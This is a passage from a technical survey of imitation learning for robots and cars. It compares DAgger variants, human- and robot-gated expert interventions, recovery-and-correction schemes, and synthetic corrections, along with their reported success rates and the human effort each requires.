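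where $\hat y_{<n}$ is the student's text so far. The extra information can also be an error message from running the student's code, or a written comment on its answer, as in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026). This produces a stronger teacher without a larger model. But a teacher that knows that 17 × 23 is 391 may favor writing "391" immediately, and a student that copies this habit will be guessing on the next problem.

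*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that common losses for self-distillation can lead the student to a worse policy than it could have reached. The paper instead returns to DAgger's forward loss on the student's own text. Under certain local assumptions, moving towards a better teacher then always improves the student's expected reward. This result depends heavily on the teacher being better, and a teacher that skips the reasoning may not be better for a student that needs it.

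### Rare states in city traffic

DAgger adds every state of a rollout to the dataset, and most of those states are uneventful in city driving. Suppose one frame in 1,000 requires sudden braking for a pedestrian. A policy that never brakes for pedestrians still agrees with the expert on 99.9% of frames, so its average error is low despite this failure. One such mistake can also end the drive, so $u$ is close to $T$. Prakash, Behl and colleagues point out in the *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* that DAgger's bound is then quadratic in $T$, like behavior cloning's.

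They tested the problem in the CARLA simulator with dense traffic (*Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*). The expert was a planning program, and the first policy learned from 10 hours of its driving. In each round, they generated about 15 hours of driving with the current policy. They made two changes to DAgger:

- They kept only *critical states*, those in which the learner's braking differed most from the expert's. The threshold selected about 2 hours of driving in the first round and less as the policy improved.
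- They held the dataset at 10 hours. New critical states replaced randomly chosen parts of the original expert driving, so the added data did not get lost in a growing pile of ordinary driving.

The table shows the share of routes completed after each of three rounds. The expert itself completed about 71%.

| Method | Training conditions | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46%, 46%, 36% | 41%, 39%, 38% |
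| Critical states only | 47%, 50%, 57% | 25%, 47%, 27% |
| Critical states, fixed dataset size | 47%, 60%, 58% | 26%, 47%, 54% |
| The same, starting from demonstrations with steering noise | 47%, 63%, 63% | 31%, 48%, 60% |

With 100 routes per test, DAgger's drop from 46% to 36% could be chance, but DAgger clearly did not improve, while the modified versions did. The last row suggests that noise injection and queries address different errors. The car learns to return to its lane from steering noise, while most critical states involve braking for cars, people and red lights.

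Part of the gain came from emphasizing difficult states, whether the expert or the learner visited them. In one variant, Prakash and colleagues selected the states in the *expert's* driving on which the learner did worst. This raised the success rate in training conditions from 36% to 51%, about as much as selecting critical states from the learner's own driving did (50%). In a new town, however, the expert's states raised it only from 18% to 23%, while the learner's raised it to 33%.

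Selecting states by the policy's uncertainty, a natural choice when the expert's time is limited, worked less well. It raised the success rate only to 39% in training conditions and lowered it from 40% to 36% in new weather. The resulting policies braked so often that they frequently ran out of time.

Results in a new town with new weather depended heavily on the random seed used in training. In the main comparison, the full method scored 25% and the policy trained on noisy demonstrations alone scored 26%. Averaged over five seeds, the full method scored 27.0%, the policy trained on noisy demonstrations alone scored 14.6%, and standard DAgger, starting from the same noisy demonstrations, scored 17.8%.

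## Collecting corrections from human experts

The Mario planner and the off-road controller could label any state without controlling the game or the car. No such program exists for most skills that engineers want robots to copy, so a person has to supply the labels, and DAgger's procedure is poorly suited to people.

### Why people make difficult DAgger experts

Drivers turn the wheel a little, see what the car does and adjust, rather than working out a steering angle from a single image. When the learner has full control ($\beta_i=0$), the person's action never reaches the wheels, so they get no feedback. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured the effect in a pilot study. Ten people taught a robot to push one object clear of a group, both by steering it themselves and by labelling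 the states that a learned policy had visited. With 60 trajectories, the policies trained on their demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on the retroactive labels 40%.

The retroactive labels were often highly inconsistent. Random mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation, because when Laskey and colleagues gave both methods random labels with a probability of 30% in a simulated grid world, both still reached the expert's level at about the same rate. People who have to guess what their command would have done may make more systematic errors. A poor policy also gets the robot into awkward positions, and recovering from them can be harder to learn than the task itself. An earlier project recommended showing people slowed-down video, which gives them more time but still no feedback.

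*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations (2022)* points out that people rely on memory, so someone who meets the same state twice may act differently. If they steer left around an obstacle once and right the next time, a network that averages the two actions will steer straight at it.

DAgger can give the person some control by keeping $\beta_i$ above zero, but then control switches between the person and the policy at random. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) started with $\beta=0.85$ and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. Once the person has control, they keep it for $1/(1-\beta)$ steps on average, which is 6.7 steps in the first round and 1.8 in the fifth. To a person driving a car, the car seems to respond late, so they turn the wheel further, and the car overshoots when their commands get through. Aviation engineers call similar behavior pilot-induced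 oscillation.

In a driving simulator, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. But the learner was also choosing more of the actions by then, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

A half-trained learner can also do damage while it collects data, as DAgger's poor rollouts on the simulated Humanoid suggested. Kelly and colleagues took precautions when they moved to a real car. A safety driver sat in it throughout, a second person gave commands through an auxiliary wheel and pedals, and the parked cars the policy had to avoid were simulated.

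### The person decides when to act

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it. In the driving experiments it worked as follows:

1. Engineers train a first policy on 10,000 steps of ordinary driving.
2. The policy drives while a person watches.
3. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over by turning the wheel, steer back to safety and press a button to return control.
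4. The software stores the observations and the person's actions between takeover and return. It adds nothing from the rest of the drive to the training data.
5. After about 2,000 stored steps, engineers retrain the policy on all the data. They do this five times.

Such a stretch of human control is an *intervention*. The threshold that triggers it is the person's own judgment, but HG-DAgger also estimates a numerical one. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and its *doubt* is

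$$d=\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands. The software records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values. After 40 takeovers, the threshold would be the average of the last ten, which came from the better-trained policies.

Kelly and colleagues used this threshold to judge the finished policy. It had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in simulated states where the doubt was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in states above it. They suggest using the doubt to switch controllers automatically. But the threshold is an average, so the doubt must have been below it at some of the person's takeovers. An automatic switch set to this value would have missed those.

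Each policy drove the real car for about a kilometre. The behavior-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one virtual car, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one virtual car, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues say this is too little data for firm conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than DAgger.

The person makes fewer corrections as the policy improves, and the last round produced fewer than 2,000 stored steps because they rarely had to step in. They still have to pay attention for the whole drive, and the method is unsuitable for tasks in which they can't recognize danger and react quickly.

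### The robot decides when to ask

With a *robot-gated* method, the person does not have to watch constantly. Software estimates how much the learner needs help and alerts the person when the estimate crosses a threshold. An early example is SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). A second network predicts how far the learner's action is from the expert's, without querying the expert, and switches control to the expert if the predicted difference is too large.

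A large difference isn't always dangerous. A gripper moving through empty space can take many routes, but a few millimetres matter when it closes on an object. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two other estimates. *Novelty* is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, where that chance is discounted for the time completion takes.

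The user of ThriftyDAgger chooses how often the robot should ask for help. If the target is 1% of steps, the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of their values in states the robot has already visited. Either test can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the target. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice the target. The person keeps control until the policy's action is close to theirs and the estimated risk is below its median.

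After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy completed the ring task on its own in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. But ThriftyDAgger's requests led to longer interventions, so its policy learned from about twice as much human control as HG-DAgger's. In successful training episodes, the person made an average of 43.6 actions in 0.88 interventions with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20.3 actions in 1.49 interventions with HG-DAgger.

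Whether this was more work depends on how long each switch of control takes the person. If a switch takes as much time as $L$ actions, the burden per episode is $0.88L+43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L+20.3$ for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger is less work only if $L$ is above about 38. This comparison leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

To test the effect of that watching, Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots for 350 steps. With the robot-gated methods, the participants played a card-matching game between requests for help. LazyDAgger, an extension of SafeDAgger, keeps the person in control for longer to reduce the number of switches between human and robot control.

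| Method | Interventions | Steps spent controlling a robot | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With HG-DAgger, people gave the robots their full attention but still placed about half as many rings as with ThriftyDAgger, and they reported more frustration and mental load. ThriftyDAgger's advantage is less clear with only one robot to watch. On a physical cable-routing task, its policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10.

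### Showing the plan before acting

ThriftyDAgger keeps the same budget however well the robot performs its task, and it discards the action the robot was planning when it asked for help. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) uses that planned action to set the threshold for asking and to reduce the person's work. The method, ASkDAgger (Active Skill-level Data Aggregation), is for robots that already have skills such as grasping and inserting but must learn where to apply them.

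In one experiment, a robot arm learned to insert colored bolts into a model engine. Each attempt went through these steps:

1. The robot receives a command, such as to insert the red bolt at location 3, and a camera image. Its policy chooses where to pick and where to place.
2. The software computes the policy's uncertainty about this plan and updates the threshold.
3. If the uncertainty reaches the threshold, the software shows the plan to the person. It also does this at random 20% of the time.
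4. The person approves the plan or clicks on the right locations. If the rejected plan would have been right for another command (the yellow bolt, say), they can also relabel it with that command.
5. The robot acts. The software stores an approved plan, a correction or a relabelled plan as a demonstration and retrains the policy. If it didn't ask, it stores no demonstration.

The threshold follows a target that the user chooses. In the bolt experiment the target was a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that the person should see 90% of the robot's wrong plans before it carries them out. If the threshold alone catches a share $\sigma_\gamma$ of the wrong plans and random checks happen with probability $p$, the total is

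$$\sigma=\sigma_\gamma+p(1-\sigma_\gamma).$$

With $\sigma=0.9$ and $p=0.2$, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of wrong plans. If the recent record contained 40 wrong plans, the software would set the threshold just low enough for 35 of them to exceed it.

Nobody has checked the plans that the software didn't ask about, so the software has to estimate their errors. It uses the checked plans to fit a curve that relates uncertainty to the chance of a mistake. It then uses this curve to randomly label each unchecked plan "right" or "wrong" and computes the threshold. It repeats this several times and takes the median threshold. It also adjusts older uncertainty values, because uncertainty tends to fall as the policy learns. In a test on handwritten digits with a target of 90%, this procedure caught 89.9% of the errors. Without the random labels it caught only 62.8%, because most of the checked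 cases had high uncertainty and the software set the threshold too high.

Luijkx and colleagues timed the person's work in a 45-minute recording of the bolt experiment. Approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, correcting one took 7.0 and relabelling one took 7.5. Resetting the bolts, issuing the command, running the policy and moving the arm took another 33 seconds per attempt. Approving a plan instead of correcting it therefore roughly halved the time the person spent answering, but shortened the whole cycle by only 8%, from about 40 to 37 seconds. Relabelling needs no extra robot movement, so it adds a demonstration in about 8 seconds.

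In simulation, ASkDAgger needed far fewer corrections than SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger to reach equal or better performance. The savings depend on approvals taking little effort. When approving, relabelling and correcting were counted as equal effort, ASkDAgger took the most effort to train, though it still did better with unfamiliar objects. The teacher in these comparisons was a program, and Luijkx and colleagues say that studies with human participants are still needed to measure the mental load.

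The method also relies on plans that a person can easily check before the robot moves, such as an arrow from a bolt to a hole. It doesn't suit steering, because nobody can approve commands several times a second.

### Confident errors

A robot-gated method works only if the learner is uncertain when it is wrong. If all the networks in an ensemble learned from the same misleading data, they may misclassify a shadow as the edge of the road. Their disagreement is then low, so the software doesn't query the expert.

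Lowering the threshold catches more of these errors but wastes the person's time. In the digit test, the software had to query about 45% of the digits the network got right in order to catch 90% of the network's errors. Catching the rest would require querying almost every digit.

Random checks are the other safeguard. If a robot makes the same confident mistake ten times and the software picks 20% of its plans at random to be checked, the chance that nobody sees the mistake is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. But the robot will usually carry out the wrong plan a few times before anyone sees the mistake, which is acceptable if it misplaces a bolt but not if it is driving a car.

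ASkDAgger also gives confident errors priority in training once a person has found them. With Luijkx and colleagues' settings, the software replays a new demonstration from a confident failure (an uncertainty of 0.1) about 60 times as often as one from an equally confident success. When the training switched to a very different set of objects, the robot learned better with these priorities than without them. It isn't obvious why, because the software also reduces the weight of frequently replayed examples, which on average cancels the extra emphasis.

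Human-gated methods avoid this problem as long as the person is paying attention. A supervisor can see that the car is heading for the verge regardless of the networks' variance. But a supervisor's attention fails when they have several robots to watch, or one that hardly ever makes mistakes.

### What an intervention leaves out

Suppose a car starts to drift at step 100. The person notices, takes over at step 115 and steers the car back to the middle of the lane by step 135. HG-DAgger stores steps 115 to 135.

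The learner's actions led to the first state in the intervention, but the person's actions led to all the others. By the second half of the intervention, the data may show ordinary good driving. If the next policy corrects more weakly than the person did, it will pass through states that neither the demonstrations nor the intervention covered. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes labels for all the states the learner visits. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe this as a trade-off, since the person gives better labels but for states that match the learner's less closely.

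The data also contain no labels for steps 100 to 114, where the mistake happened. A policy trained on the intervention may learn to return to the lane without learning not to leave it. Adding the learner's own actions from those steps would teach it to leave the lane, as Pomerleau's swerves would have done. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, mark the 15 frames before each takeover so that a training method can treat them differently from both corrections and successful driving. Other methods treat an intervention as a negative reward, which discourages what the learner did but doesn't supply the right action. A person could add the right action afterwards by labelling the recording, but would again be working without feedback.

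The timing of the takeover changes what the data cover. If the person waits too long, the corrections begin far from the path, and the smaller errors before them go unlabelled. In HG-DAgger, a late takeover may also raise the doubt threshold, because the networks have had more time to reach unfamiliar states. If the person is too cautious, they take over in states the learner would have recovered from, and the data leave out the states its mistakes would have led to.

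### Going back before going on

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the person does after taking over from a two-armed robot during a long task, such as putting a shirt on a hanger. Usually, the person finishes the current step from wherever the robot is. If the hanger has missed the collar and bunched up the fabric, that can take a difficult maneuver that appears only once or twice in the training data.

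RaC divides the intervention into two segments. Suppose the person takes over at step $t$. A *recovery segment* ends in a state like those that the original demonstrations passed through before step $t$, for example with the hanger back above the flattened shirt. A *correction segment* ends in a state like those after step $t$, with the hanger inside the collar. RaC has two rules:

- The person always recovers first and then corrects.
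- The episode ends as soon as the correction is complete. If the robot carried on, it would collect data for later steps of the task from states that the person had partly brought about.

The recovery segment undoes progress, so it would ordinarily count as a bad demonstration. But it is easier to learn, because many positions of the shirt and hanger are good enough for another attempt, while only a few count as success. The correction then starts from a familiar state, where it adds to what the policy learns from the demonstrations.

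A policy that can go back can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and the robot manages to recover after 90% of failures, its chance of success within three attempts is

$$0.6\,(1+0.36+0.36^2)\approx0.89,$$

where 0.36 is the chance of failing and then recovering. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A robot that misjudges the position of the collar may misjudge it in the same way every time, and no number of retries will help. Nor will going back help with a spill or a tear.

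Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes they examined in DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. They tested RaC on three real tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeout box) and one simulated task. RaC achieved higher success rates than HG-DAgger-style corrections and outperformed earlier work while using a tenth of the data collection time. The comparison with earlier work relies partly on another group's results on similar tasks, so differences in equipment may explain some of the gap. The success rate also rose in proportion to the number of recoveries in a run, which is consistent with retries causing the improvement.

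Hu and colleagues present recovery as a departure from HG-DAgger, but Kelly and colleagues had also told their HG-DAgger drivers to return to a safe region first. On a road, the same movement recovers the car and takes it further along its route, whereas recovery and progress require different movements in tasks where going back means undoing something.

### Devices that follow the learner

A person can take over quickly only if their controls already match the robot's position. Many robot arms copy the movements of a smaller *leader arm* that the person holds. If the leader's elbow is 0.3 radians from the robot's at takeover, either the robot's elbow jerks by that amount or the person has to line up the two arms first, while the robot's mistake gets worse.

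Ai and colleagues built the JoyLo+ interface to remove this mismatch. Motors in its leader arms follow the joint positions that the policy commands, so the person's controls are already aligned with the robot. Copper electrodes in the grips sense when the person takes hold, and the system immediately gives them control of the arms, torso, wheels and grippers together. The motors then only support the weight of the leader arms. When the person lets go, the policy plans again from the new position. A short delay prevents the policy from taking back control if the person's grip slips for a moment. The parts for a pair of seven-joint leader arms cost about \$1,257. Hu and colleagues instead use ordinary virtual-reality controllers, with software that lets the person take over without first lining them up with the robot.

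Over four rounds of correction and retraining on eight tasks, the time people spent in control per episode fell by an average of 72%. Better policies presumably account for most of the drop, though the operators may also have become quicker.

An aligned leader arm makes the start of an intervention smoother, but the person still replaces the learner completely. *Residual* correction keeps both in play. *Compliant Residual DAgger (2025)* takes this approach, with a handle that measures force. The person pushes the arm while the policy continues to run, and a second policy learns the corrections to add to the first one's actions:

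$$a=\hat\pi(s)+r(s).$$

The earlier one-number system, $x'=1.2x+u$, shows why this can produce more useful states. The faulty learner uses $u=-0.1x$, so its error grows by 10% per step. An expert who takes over uses $u=-0.7x$ and halves the error each step, leaving 3% of it after five steps. If the expert instead adds a gentle push of $r=-0.3x$ to the learner's action, the error shrinks by 20% per step and 33% is left after five. The recording then has more states away from the path, and the learner's own behavior still affects all of them.

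The benefit depends on the expert pushing gently, because pushing as hard as they would to steer leads to the same states as a full takeover. Wang and Kantor object that force-feedback and residual devices still leave the expert with the laborious task of staying close to the learner's path. They propose adapting the recorded interventions by computer instead.

### Where a correction is worth most

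Experts have limited time, so it matters which states they correct. The value of a correction depends on how often the learner visits a state, how likely it is to make a mistake there and how serious the mistake is. Suppose a robot makes errors in 20% of its reaching movements and 5% of its grasps, and each reaching error lowers the chance of success by 1 percentage point, while each grasping error lowers it by 60 points. Grasping errors then reduce the chance of success 15 times as much overall, although reaching errors are four times as common. A rule based only on uncertainty would probably direct the expert to the reaching movements.

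Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure the cost of a mistake with a score called SCRIM. They hold the learned policy fixed and train an adversary that adds small disturbances $\delta$ to its actions to make the robot fail. A second network learns $\bar Q(s,a)$, which is higher the more likely the robot is to fail after action $a$ in state $s$. The *criticality* of a state is the most that an allowed disturbance can raise this value above that of the expert's action:

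$$C_\epsilon(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j}\bar Q\big(s,\pi^*(s)+\delta\big)-\bar Q\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big).$$

The limits $\epsilon_j$ were 0.2 for a hammering task and 0.005 for three others, on a scale where actions run from $-1$ to 1.

In a demonstration of picking up a hammer and driving in a nail, criticality was highest just before the gripper closed on the handle. A slight misalignment at that moment makes the hammer fall later, even though nothing seems to be happening yet. Simple rules of thumb failed to identify this moment because the distance to the hammer stayed small for the rest of the task, and the size of the robot's movements changed at several points, not all of them critical.

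Criticality differs from ThriftyDAgger's risk. If the hammer has already fallen out of reach, risk is high because the robot will fail, but criticality is near zero because no action would change the outcome. If a person can reset the scene, helping at that point might rescue the attempt, but it wouldn't help the policy learn to grasp, whereas a correction just before the grasp would.

Ciftci and colleagues suggest that such scores could trigger interventions, although their experiments use them to select and reweight existing demonstrations. Before a robot could use the score to decide when to ask an expert, the formula would need to use the learner's action in place of the expert's, which is what the robot would be asking for. The learned value also assumes that the adversary keeps disturbing the robot afterwards, so an early state can look harmless only because a later disturbance would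 have ruined the attempt anyway. Training the adversary also takes many attempts in which the robot is meant to fail, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with real equipment.

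## The strategies compared and combined

The table compares the usual form of each strategy. "Expert queries" includes both DAgger's labels and human interventions.

| | Synthetic data | Extra cameras or devices | Noise injection | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the off-trajectory states | The engineers' choice of alteration | The positions of the cameras | Random disturbances of a size the engineers set | The learner's own mistakes |
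| Source of the observation | Computation | Real sensor | Real sensor | Real sensor |
| Source of the action label | Formula, planner or adapted recording | Usually a formula | The expert's intended action | The expert's action |
| Expert time | Little beyond the demonstrations | None beyond the demonstrations | About the same, but more tiring | Labels or interventions, plus watching the learner |
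| Equipment and computing | Cheap for shifted images, expensive for a simulator or learned model | Mounts and calibration before recording starts | Electronic control of the machine's commands | Takeover controls, and retraining after each round |
| Exposure to unsafe behavior | None while making the data | No more than in a normal demonstration | Deliberate deviations under an expert's control | A half-trained policy acts |
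| Main source of error | Wrong labels, or unrealistic images and physics | Wrong labels, and surroundings that reacted to the expert's real position | Disturbances unlike the learner's errors | Inconsistent or missing human labels, or an expert that sees more than the learner |

### What decides the choice

The best strategy often depends most on whether engineers can compute the corrective label. A formula gives a reasonable steering angle for a car half a metre off center, so asking a person for it wastes their time. Engineers have no formula for freeing a hanger from a bunched-up shirt, so synthetic data helps there only if software can adapt a correction that a person has already made.

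The choice of strategy also depends on whether anyone can predict the learner's mistakes. Shifted images, side cameras and random disturbances mostly cover states near the demonstrations. If the policy gets stuck against an obstacle that the expert always avoided, slightly larger disturbances probably won't help. If the machine can fail safely, watching a few dozen rollouts before collecting more data is an easy way to see what mistakes the policy makes.

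The strategies also require work at different times. A simulator takes a lot of work to build, but each synthetic correction then takes little more than computing time. Human corrections need less preparation, but each one takes someone's time. A team with one task may therefore do best with human corrections, even if a team with a hundred similar tasks would do better with a simulator.

### A hundred corrections or a hundred more demonstrations

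Ai and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison of extra demonstrations and expert corrections in *I3L*, using two simulated and six physical tasks. For each task, they trained a base policy on 100 demonstrations (75 for the strawberry task). They then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 correction trajectories, collected in four rounds of 25 with retraining after each round. As in HG-DAgger, they trained only on the parts of the correction trajectories in which the expert had control. They tested each policy 25 times on physical tasks and 250 times on simulated ones.

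The last column divides the gain from corrections by the gain from demonstrations.

| Task | Base policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 correction trajectories | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 16.5 |
| Open a fridge, pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% | – |
| Hang a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% | 1.5 |
| Insert a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% | 3.2 |
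| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% | 1.3 |
| Put books in a basket | 12% | 52% | 92% | 2.0 |
| Put popcorn in a microwave | 20% | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Turn on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% | 2.3 |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% | 2.1 |

On average, the extra demonstrations raised success by 32.7 percentage points and the corrections by 68.3. If gains were proportional to the amount of data, each demonstration would add 0.327 points and each correction trajectory 0.683. With costs $c_D$ and $c_C$, corrections would be the better purchase as long as

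$$\frac{0.683}{c_C}>\frac{0.327}{c_D},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{c_C}{c_D}<2.1 .$$

The four longest tasks took about 83 seconds on average. If resetting the scene takes another minute, each demonstration takes about 2.4 minutes of work, and a correction trajectory would be a better use of time unless it took more than 5 minutes.

Real gains are not proportional, partly because success can't exceed 100%. After the first 100 correction trajectories, another 100 could add at most 6.1 points on average. Gains can also start slowly. In the breakfast task, the first 100 demonstrations produced a policy that succeeded 4% of the time, and the next 100 added 72 points. The robot must complete all six stages of the task. If each stage independently succeeds 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds $0.6^6\approx5\%$ of the time. At 95% per stage, the whole task succeeds 74% of the time.

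The break-even ratio therefore depends on the task and on how much data the team already has. For the six physical tasks alone, it is 1.7. In the strawberry task, the first 25 correction trajectories raised success to 75.6%, compared with 55.6% for 100 demonstrations, so corrections would have been the better choice even if each had cost more than four times as much as a demonstration. The ratio may not matter much to a team that needs 90% reliability, because extra demonstrations did not reach that level on any task.

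The apparent harm from extra demonstrations in the fridge task may be bad luck in training, because Ai and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds but always used the same trained network.

### Where the gain came from, and what it cost

Most of the gain comes from correcting the base policy's failures, and repeated rounds add only a small part. In the simulated tasks, Ai and colleagues also collected all 100 correction trajectories in one batch, using the base policy throughout. This gave 89.2% on strawberries and 80.0% on the fridge task, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% after four rounds.

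A single batch also saves computing. Each training run of the large pretrained model used on five of the tasks took about seven hours on eight H100 processors, so three additional rounds use about 168 processor-hours.

The training method mattered more than the number of rounds. Even with a hundred correction trajectories, residual correction lowered success below the base policy's on both simulated tasks, to 46.8% and 19.6%. Training on every recorded frame, including the learner's own actions, gave 88.0% success on the fridge task but only 10.8% on strawberries.

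The study matches the number of trajectories but not the human effort. Ai and colleagues measured how long people had control, but not how long they watched. In a separate test with three operators, between 40% and 55% of the retained episodes needed no takeover, so they added nothing to the training data, but someone still had to supervise them. The amount of intervention also varied by operator. In the first round, one had control for 35% of the time and the other two for about 16%.

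In the simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene, but a planning program generated both the demonstrations and the corrective movements. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about human effort, although they produced the two most lopsided results in the table. The study also doesn't compare corrections with synthetic data or noise injection.

### Other comparisons on equal budgets

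The number of demonstrations can be a very poor measure of the labor needed to collect them. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) compares demonstrations that people performed themselves with demonstrations they gave by remotely controlling a humanoid robot. In a curtain-pulling task, 200 human demonstrations scored 53.3% and 50 robot demonstrations scored 56.7%. Robot collection needed two people, one of them just to reset the scene and the robot, and the 200 human demonstrations took 27% less labor in total. Each robot demonstration took about 5.5 times as much labor as a human one.

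Hu and colleagues matched budgets by the number of frames people recorded. They increased the number of full demonstrations on only one physical task, hanging a shirt. On that task, RaC's recoveries and corrections matched the performance of full demonstrations with at most half as much data. Ordinary HG-DAgger corrections also beat full demonstrations, which supports Ai and colleagues' result with a different robot and a different measure of data. However, Hu and colleagues also trained on rollouts that succeeded without help and did not count them towards the budget, so this comparison, too, leaves out some supervision time.

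The closest comparison of synthetic and human corrections is a simulated experiment in *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024). A robot has to fit an object into a receptacle, but the position it is given for the receptacle may be several centimetres wrong. IntervenGen runs the policy in a new arrangement, with a new position error, until the robot makes contact in the wrong place. It then adapts a recorded human recovery to the receptacle's true position, much as MimicGen adapts demonstrations, and keeps the result if the task succeeds. The table shows the results of adding different data to the same base data.

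| Added corrections | Human time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% |
| 10 human | 3.6 minutes | 6% |
| 100 human | 29.9 minutes | 46% |
| 100 synthetic, from 10 human | 3.6 minutes | 24% |
| 200 synthetic, from 10 human | 3.6 minutes | 34% |
| 1,000 synthetic, from 10 human | 3.6 minutes | 70% |
| 5,000 synthetic, from 10 human | 3.6 minutes | 88% |

Matching 100 human corrections took between 200 and 1,000 synthetic ones, perhaps because the synthetic corrections all reused the same ten recoveries. Synthetic corrections were still far more effective per minute of human time.

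The human time saved was only 26 minutes. Building a simulator, dividing the task into steps and tracking the objects would take much longer, so the savings justify the work only if a team can reuse the system or if human corrections are much slower to collect.

When Hoque and colleagues generated 1,000 corrections without running the policy to produce new mistakes, success was 52% instead of 70%. All these rates are probably somewhat high, because they come from the best of about 40 saved versions of each policy, with 50 trials per version. The robot also received the receptacle's true position as soon as it made contact, which real touch sensors don't provide. When it received only the direction to the receptacle, success fell to 66%.

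IntervenGen assumes rigid objects, slow movements and known object positions while it generates data. It also addresses only one cause of a policy leaving the expert's path, a wrong estimate of where an object is. For cloth or fast contact, the number of synthetic corrections needed to match one human correction could be quite different.

A few other matched tests used programmed experts. DART and DAgger performed equally well on simulated robots, while DAgger clearly beat training on an equal amount of expert driving on the off-road track. None of the studies discussed here compares side cameras with human corrections on equal budgets, or synthetic corrections with human ones collected on a physical robot. The evidence on cameras, noise and takeovers for lane keeping comes from separate projects with different cars and measures, so it isn't enough to rank them.

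### Asking a programmed expert about synthetic states

An expert that is a program can label a state that the machine has never visited. Galashov, Merel and Heess, in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts* (2022), use this to combine synthetic data with expert queries. Their method, augmented policy cloning, takes each recorded state $s$, adds $M$ small random changes $\delta_j$ and asks the expert what it would do in each altered state. The loss for one recorded pair $(s,a)$ is

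$$\mathcal L=-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\pi\big(\pi^*(s+\delta_j)\mid s+\delta_j\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert.

The earlier system $x'=1.2x+u$, with the expert $u=-0.7x$, shows the benefit of asking the expert to label synthetic states. Suppose the recording contains only $x=0$ and the action 0. If software changes the state to 0.1 but keeps the old action, the learner is taught to make no correction, and errors will grow by 20% per step. If the software asks the expert instead, the new label is $-0.07$, which gives the correct gain of $-0.7$ without the system ever leaving zero.

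Galashov and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: a humanoid running, a humanoid running through walled corridors, and a robot inserting a peg. The experts were neural networks already trained by reinforcement learning. Augmented policy cloning needed far fewer expert trajectories than behavior cloning to reach a high reward. Adding noise to the states but keeping the old actions did about as well as behavior cloning. (Unlike the chopsticks robot's target poses, these old actions did not serve as corrections.)

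The advantage was larger when the learner was a smaller network than the expert. It also held when the learner had to find the peg's target from a camera image while the expert received the target's exact position. Behavior cloning failed at that task, with or without the added noise.

Galashov and colleagues also used the method within DAgger, by querying the expert at states near those the learner visited. In both humanoid tasks, the learner improved with fewer environment steps than with ordinary DAgger. The rollouts show roughly where the learner goes, and the extra queries add how the expert would respond to small deviations from there.

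The altered states may be physically impossible. A random change in joint angles could put a humanoid's foot below the floor, where the expert's answer is of little use. The expert also has to answer quickly. With $M=10$, a 1,000-step trajectory needs 10,000 extra queries for each pass through the data. A planner that takes a tenth of a second per answer would need about 17 minutes for that, and a person could not do it.

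### Expanding interventions with fitted noise

Experts can't say what to do in thousands of synthetic states, so *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) uses software to add states around the corrections they have already made. It uses the policy's own errors to choose the noise that generates these states.

As in DART, comparing the policy's predicted actions with the recorded intervention gives a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which sets the shape of the noise. DART also requires a guess at how large the finished policy's errors will be, whereas Wang and Kantor estimate this in a simulator.

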